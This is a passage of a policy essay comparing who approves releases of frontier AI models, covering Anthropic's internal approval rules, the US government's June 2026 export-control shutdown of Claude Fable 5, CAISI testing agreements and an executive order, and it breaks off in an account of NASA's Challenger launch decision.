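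The officer also approves individual development and deployment decisions, and reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Giving both jobs to one person makes sense because a contract can commit the company to a release in advance. But the policy doesn't cover disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. If either can refuse approval, Anthropic has a second approval of the kind Sah and Stiglitz analysed, although the officer works for a company that the chief executive runs. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, the officer's role is only advisory.

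Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model, so a launch need not wait for one. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the procedure for sending decisions to the board applies to the full reports. The board may therefore receive its first formal account of a launch months afterwards.

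### When the board and the Trust must agree

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. It has more say over the rules and who sits on the board than over any particular model.

| | Ordinary Risk Report | Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve | Approve | Propose |
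| Board | Learns afterwards | Must also approve | Approves |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learns afterwards | Must also approve | Advises |

The middle column covers what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. A second approval makes sense here because a company can nearly always point to a competitor, and if every company does this, each may go ahead with something that all of them consider too dangerous.

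However, the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting its terms, which would include judging whether the argument played a major role. The people whose decision would need approval therefore also decide whether to refer it. They could base their case on the model's safeguards, mention competitors in passing and keep the decision for themselves. The board and the Trust would see the finished report and might object, but the model could already be in use by then.

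The board's right to approve changes to the policy may matter more than any single release. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. That could be true, but the argument would also be convenient for a company that wanted to keep developing models.

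Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their response may come about five weeks after the executives' decision. Anthropic says it will try to move this review earlier.

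The company also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The Trust can partly compensate for this, because since 29 April it has been able to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

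Employees may be a better check than either body. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and some will know the systems well enough to notice an omission. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one director must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. But employees cannot delay a release. In July, Anthropic also stopped promising the full report to all staff with regular clearance, citing sensitive information and the company's growth.

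### The prospectus

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to disclose in its prospectus who controls the company. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose three of the seven directors. The Trust appoints the other four and can remove them.

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, looked for a rule requiring decisions about dangerous models to go to the board. "I don't think I've seen any explicit mandate," he told Stokel-Walker. His remark concerns a prospectus, which is written for investors and need not describe every internal procedure, but it is consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the board normally hears about the decision afterwards.

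The Trust could presumably use its majority to replace a chief executive who made reckless releases, but OpenAI's history suggests that this would be hard. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, but a board would face the same difficulty in a dispute about a model. Directors whose only remedy is to dismiss the chief executive may tolerate a doubtful release that they would have rejected in a vote on the release alone.

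Frazier also called the Trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to select the first trustees, which might preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Outsiders will not know which until the trustees disagree with the founders about a decision that involves a lot of money.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing the model generally. Version 3.1 of the policy probably governed the decision, because it was in force from 2 April until version 3.2 replaced it on 29 April. The policy lists no later change to who approves a Risk Report, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably had the final say. The Trust did not yet have its explicit power to request an external review.

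A limited release to selected customers is hard to classify under Anthropic's current policy, which has separate rules for public deployment and internal use. The company must publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. For an internal model, it has 30 days to do so after concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If the officer decides that a limited release is not public, the company may have more time to publish its analysis, even though people outside it are already using the model.

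According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This counts in favour of letting executives decide, because they appear to have accepted a commercial loss without the board forcing them to. A limited release is also easier to reverse than a general one.

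But Amodei gave this account himself, months later, and outsiders don't know what the board or the Trust advised. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from thezvi, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing at a near-term loss, but notes that at other times it does not, or is forced to act as it does in ways that are not obvious. One episode of restraint cannot show how the same two people would decide if a competitor were a week from launch.

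### Amodei's statement of 30 November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) argued that companies needed to slow AI development, but that stopping it was neither feasible nor desirable. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. He wrote that "we recently decided" on the higher standard, wording that does not show whether the board or the Trust took part.

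Anthropic will extend the delay in training its latest model if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause evidently does not cover all new models, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

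Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the work begins, and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The objection is fair, though Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a filing to investors on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepted that there had been some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk gives outsiders some reason to believe the company, but they still can't judge whether six weeks is enough.

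Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. The wait is meant to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. It restricts internal use, where OpenAI's approval procedure was weak before the attack on Hugging Face. For the wait to be useful, someone must examine the model during it and have the power to extend it. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and much work on making a model more reliable could plausibly count as both safety and capability research.

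Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of that 60-day minimum. His plan, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would also require frontier companies to assess risks when they begin training a model, when they begin using it internally and when they launch it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, for which Amodei proposed no figures.

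He is asking for a veto over decisions he now makes. He argues that voluntary restraint fails if even one company refuses to join in: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The US government had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models in June, but it used export-control powers to do so (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). A law written for AI could specify in advance what evidence companies need.

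David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would gain from rules their smaller competitors could not afford. He pointed to the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which meets much of the objection about expense. But the exemption leaves a gap, because safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Like any review body, the regulator would also need its own testers for its veto to be effective.

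### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, gives the decision to an internal governance body. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, this body must approve a safety case before the general release of any model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework extends this review to some large-scale uses inside the company.

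Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access. A safety review may have led to the restriction, but companies also restrict access when they lack computing capacity or want to try a product on a few customers. The restriction alone is weak evidence that the governance body changed anything.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 assigned release decisions to a leadership team. Researchers, product staff and other reviewers assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and the leaders approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also implied that the industry did not need to slow down. His position is consistent if he trusts each company to recognise its own dangerous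 models, but Amodei says the public cannot rely on companies to do that.

### What outside rules ask for

Neither California nor the European Union requires a company to give release decisions to a separate body. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures these reviews happen. A company can comply while leaving the final decision to its chief executive.

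A developer may comply with SB 53 through a different document from the one people usually read. Anthropic addresses the law's definitions of catastrophic risk in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaching the policy's approval procedure does not automatically break the law. Critics of OpenAI's separate governance framework raised the same problem.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and assurance, or independent checks that the arrangements function. The person who manages a risk is therefore not the only one who reports on it, although the chapter does not give the checker a veto.

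The White House Accord, which the main AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds layers of review. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei wrote that it also advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with the access of an employee. If companies did all of this, a board committee could compare management's account with those of the auditor and the evaluators. But the Accord has no legal force, so a company can drop the parts it finds inconvenient. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement.

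### Internal audit and a board for internal use

Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), argued for internal audit, which large companies in other industries already use. Internal auditors test whether a company's risk management works and report directly to the board, not to the executives whose work they examine. At Anthropic, they could check whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was sending the right cases to the board. They could also receive complaints from employees who do not trust management.

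Schuett acknowledged that executives can capture internal auditors and that audits slow a company down. Capture is the stronger objection, because auditors who depend on executives for access, pay or promotion may avoid scrutinising them closely. A board can reduce this risk by controlling the auditors' budget and appointing their head. Even then, auditors mostly examine whether a process works, so they may miss a bad release that a good process approved.

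*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, proposed an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise how companies use models internally before selling them. Internal use is continuous, and engineers may try new versions every day, so examining each one would hold up harmless work. If the board examined only important cases, it would depend on the engineers to identify them. It would probably do better to approve the conditions for a whole class of uses and review them again only when those conditions change.

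These proposals would improve many companies' written arrangements, which are often poor. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the four areas assessed was risk governance, which includes decision-making. The study rated only the documents, so a company could raise its score by describing a committee, even if that committee never refused anything, but would earn no points for holding a model back for four months.

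## The US government and frontier models: testing agreements, an export-control order and an unpublished framework

No federal law requires an AI company to get permission before it releases a frontier model. The US government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements under which its experts test models early. In June 2026 it also used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw a model that was already on sale. It is unclear whether the government's model testers had any say in the decision.

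### Testing agreements with a small technical unit

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Neither announcement named Meta.

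NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, which agencies often use for cooperation that neither side expects to enforce in court. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not give the legal form of the newer ones. The developers let CAISI evaluate models before public release, and often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. CAISI runs the tests, in classified facilities if necessary, and experts from other agencies may take part. NIST hopes the results will lead to "voluntary product improvements". It announced no requirement to delay a launch or fix problems CAISI finds, and no penalty for a company that stops cooperating.

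CAISI has a good claim to sign such agreements itself, because its testers know what access they need. By May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. The unit has also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI under two presidents, and this continuity matters when a company hands over a model without its safeguards. OpenAI valued the arrangement enough to press administration officials to preserve CAISI's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

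But companies might defend a tester because it is competent or because it cannot stop them, and outsiders can't easily tell which. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It relies on the companies for access and recruits from them. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his starting. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His background could raise a fair worry about capture, but removing him for that reason would make the unit less independent of politicians.

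CAISI's more serious weakness as a signatory is that it can't commit the rest of the government, so a company has no assurance that the intelligence agencies, the Treasury or even the Commerce Secretary will accept its results. In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. The Hindustan Times article also reported that the White House had told CAISI to take down the May announcement. A cabinet secretary's signature would carry more weight, though a secretary would know much less about testing.

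The government already has a procedure for this problem when the other party is a foreign state. Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, no agency may conclude an international agreement without first consulting the Secretary of State. The State Department handles requests through its Circular 175 procedure. The agency submits a memorandum explaining what it wants to sign, why, and under what legal authority. The department's lawyers review the request before a senior official authorises negotiation, signature or both. One consultation can cover a class of similar agreements. The State Department must also report agreements to Congress, and a 2022 amendment extended this duty to important non-binding ones.

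CAISI would therefore need to consult the State Department before making a binding agreement with the British government's AI Security Institute. It can sign with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, without that consultation, because the Act does not treat a contract with a private company as an international agreement. The distinction made sense when agreements with companies had few consequences for other agencies or for allies. A similar consultation now seems worth the modest delay for frontier-model agreements, with one approval covering the whole class. Agencies that might later overrule CAISI would then have to state their objections beforehand.

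### Claude Fable 5, from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

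Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. It had also told the government about the launch several times. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said the government "did not object". In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company went further, saying Anthropic had received approval to deploy.

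The two sources may both be honest. Because the arrangement was voluntary, nobody in the government had to give Anthropic a formal answer, so the company could take silence for consent and officials could later deny having consented.

Trust between Anthropic and the government was already low. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The two sides had also fallen out over who could use the earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounted that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, to which Anthropic then added about 50. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly cut off a global telecommunications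 company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cited a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Two days after the launch, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told White House officials, during a call about something else, that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials. Digital Today reported that the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient.

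At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. Herrera and Nolan described the order as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model.

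Anthropic's technical staff then went to Washington. Talks on 15 June included CAISI and Cairncross's office, and Lutnick joined by telephone from the G7 summit, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to some US organisations. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safeguard against the method described in Amazon's report, and CAISI tested it along with the original safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

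### Who tested, who negotiated and who decided

| Step | Testing | Negotiation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 9 June | Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers | Anthropic notified the government several times | Anthropic |
| Controls, 12 June | Amazon's researchers, with a review by the NSA | Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick spoke to Amodei | Lutnick |
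| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Anthropic and government experts reviewed Amazon's report | Anthropic's technical staff met officials from several agencies | Lutnick |
| Withdrawal of controls, 30 June | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | The same talks continued | Lutnick |

Lutnick had formal authority throughout, but it is harder to tell who held real authority, because Bessent took the first call from Amazon, the NSA judged the evidence and White House officials joined the argument. Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) listed the NSA, the Treasury's chief information officer, the White House science office and Cairncross among the participants. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick who in the administration would decide whether to restore access and what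 criteria that person would use (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave Congress a partial answer in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. According to S&P Global's (2026) report of the hearing, he did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's findings before 12 June. CAISI's first reported involvement was in the talks three days later, so it may have had no influence on the order.

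Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter. He said the law did not require such a review for an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Shutting down a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people therefore required less formal review than an application to export a single piece of equipment. Several agencies took part in the calls on 12 June, but nobody on a hurried call has to write down a finding that others can challenge.

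### Was the order justified?

The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government had spoken to Anthropic for hours early in the day, trying to get it to withdraw the model. President Trump's adviser David Sacks said Amodei had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort". A source close to Anthropic said the government first called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models and provided no details of the threat.

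Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude, and one blamed its "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Multiple sources in the article said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order on AI. A source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei argued on the calls that the problem was minor, and an official who wanted the model offline within 90 minutes would probably have heard that as a refusal.

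The more important disagreement is over what the method exposed. Officials told Fox Business that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and that many weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

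If Anthropic is right, the order was a false refusal, because removing Fable 5 took away nothing that attackers could not get elsewhere. But the government may have seen the method as a warning that someone would soon find a broader one. Anthropic expects people to eventually find ways to defeat AI safeguards much more widely. If that was the government's concern, the danger lies in what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, and what weaker models can do is irrelevant. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set.

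This is a respectable argument for caution, but it would also have applied to the launch on 9 June, which the government had not opposed. Amazon's report justified a change of mind only if it showed that the safeguards were weaker than officials had believed. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers considered the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted to be strong.

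The public has only Anthropic's word for that. CAISI had been told not to publish its assessments, and the NSA's review is not public either. An independent finding from either agency would have done a lot to settle the dispute, and the government could easily have released a version without the dangerous details.

Lutnick's letter justified the order differently, citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the administration was also worried about unauthorised Chinese access to Mythos. Export controls suit that worry better than they suit a faulty safeguard. A better safeguard on Fable 5 would not have dealt with it, because Mythos 5 was released with fewer safeguards and depended on Anthropic choosing its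 customers carefully. Lutnick's partial clearance on 26 June addressed it more directly by limiting Mythos 5 to trusted US organisations.

Several specialists considered the legal basis weak too. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how most people use an AI model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Just Security noted that Commerce regularly uses is-informed letters to control semiconductor exports to China, so the instrument was familiar even though this use was new. The parties settled, so no court had to decide whether the letter was lawful.

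Anthropic says the new safeguard blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The safety gain is small if weaker models can do the same things, and it came with a shutdown of more than two weeks. The government probably gained more from the promises Anthropic made to end the dispute.

### Promises with a threat behind them

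Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to assign staff and computing power to the tests, and to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. Most of this resembles CAISI's agreements, but in his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments" (letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters).

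This makes Anthropic's promises more enforceable than anything NIST has announced, although Anthropic still calls the wider standard it hopes to develop "voluntary". The arrangement also depends on one official's opinion of one company. In September Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). That gives a company a strong reason to please the Commerce Secretary, and pleasing him may not always make its models safer.

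In a statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and that this order fell short of that standard. Amodei made the same case at greater length in November.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, a week before the launch, Trump had signed the executive order that Fable 5 was supposed to test. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how dangerous a model's cyber capabilities are. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting Cairncross and other officials. NIST, CAISI's parent, is consulted on setting up the process but is not named among those the Director must consult. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*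 (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, draws attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body.

The order also called for a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together. This access period therefore comes before an early release to selected customers, which may come well before a public launch.

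The Director's power is mainly to refer models for review, because designation gives no one the right to block a model. Section 3(c) bars using the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can also avoid the review by not taking part. The test for designation covers only cyber capability, so the order does not provide for designating a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

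The NSA is well suited to this job because it knows more than CAISI about how states carry out cyberattacks, and because some of its best tests may depend on secrets that it can't share with civilians. However, almost nobody outside the agency can check its work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the review will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the time allowed is too short to find the risks.

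### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

On 26 June, the same day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to some US organisations, OpenAI said it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would give only a small group of vetted partners access in the meantime. The decision was formally OpenAI's, but the request came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused. The delay is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI would have chosen on its own.

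A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the Fable 5 order was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to defy the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could reach other laboratories. The same criticism applies to the framework. It is formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers did not follow the order's path.

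The White House's formal position is that it does not approve releases, and section 3(c) supports this. But administration officials have suggested otherwise. One told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Lutnick, announcing the end of the controls, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He may have meant only that his department had lifted its own restriction, but companies deciding whether to ignore a government request will notice the word "approve".

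The government has not published the framework. It has a reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them might help attackers or let developers train models to pass. But it could safely publish the procedure, including who will answer a company's request, by what date, what evidence the company must supply and how it can appeal. Without those rules, a company faces much of the pressure of a licence but lacks its main benefit, some assurance that the government will not reverse itself three days after launch.

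A real licensing law would also have drawbacks. Sacks has warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment and hold back innovation, and some cybersecurity executives fear that licences would help foreign competitors. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". These concerns are reasons to keep the list of covered models short and the deadlines firm, but they do little to justify an unpublished procedure, which can delay a company for just as long and less predictably.

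### The Super Intelligence Force and CAISI's move towards the White House

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former financial regulator, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and the head of the government's personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and found no stated authority over releases and no role in enforcing the Accord. The group has 120 days, or until the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

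The force is senior, but it has no known power to examine a proposed release or stop one. It might still help by settling which agency speaks for the government. Clayton has cited how financial regulators developed risk models with banks, so he may prefer shared standards to case-by-case orders.

CAISI was meanwhile becoming less independent of the White House. It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI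 testing agency officials to move to White House*. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISSI, so he may not have opposed the plan.

The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had no permanent leader, and NIST's head was serving as its acting director. The unit had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August (Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

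Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable 5 case gives them a reasonable argument. CAISI had the expertise to judge the safeguards, but it is not known to have had any part in the decision to shut the model down. Testers who could reach Bessent or Lutnick within an hour might have told them how much Amazon's report proved. An informal reporting line could provide that access sooner than an act of Congress.

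Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the unit's findings to suit the technology industry. The White House could also exaggerate a danger when it is angry with a company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and sidelines privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. An informal arrangement makes these problems worse because outsiders cannot see who gave an instruction or whether a tester refused it.

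The testers could brief the president's advisers but answer to NIST, not the White House, with a protected budget and a duty to publish their findings after removing anything dangerous. Officials could then reject a finding, but they would have to do so in public. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

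## NASA crewed flight: programme managers, technical authorities and the Administrator

A chain of senior NASA officials has reviewed crewed launches for decades, and public inquiries have examined the agency's worst decisions in far more detail than anyone has examined an AI company's. The operating unit here is the programme that flies a spacecraft, such as the Space Shuttle Program. NASA's headquarters and the Administrator, who runs the agency, are above it. The release is a crewed launch, or a crew's return in a vehicle that may be faulty. Seven people died aboard the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and seven more aboard Columbia in 2003. Senior officials had reviewed and approved both launches.

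### The advice against launching Challenger

Approval for a shuttle launch moved up through four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready (Level IV), project managers at NASA's field centres received those certificates (Level III), and the programme manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston reviewed the shuttle's readiness as a whole (Level II). About two weeks before launch, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired a final Flight Readiness Review (Level I). From 48 hours before launch, a Mission Management Team handled new problems. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this was a hierarchy, so it should have been good at preventing false approvals.

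The weak parts were the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built. Since 1982 NASA had classed them as parts with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) for launch time. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them.

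The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, reconstructed that evening from testimony. On a conference call that began at about 8.45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch if Thiokol objected.

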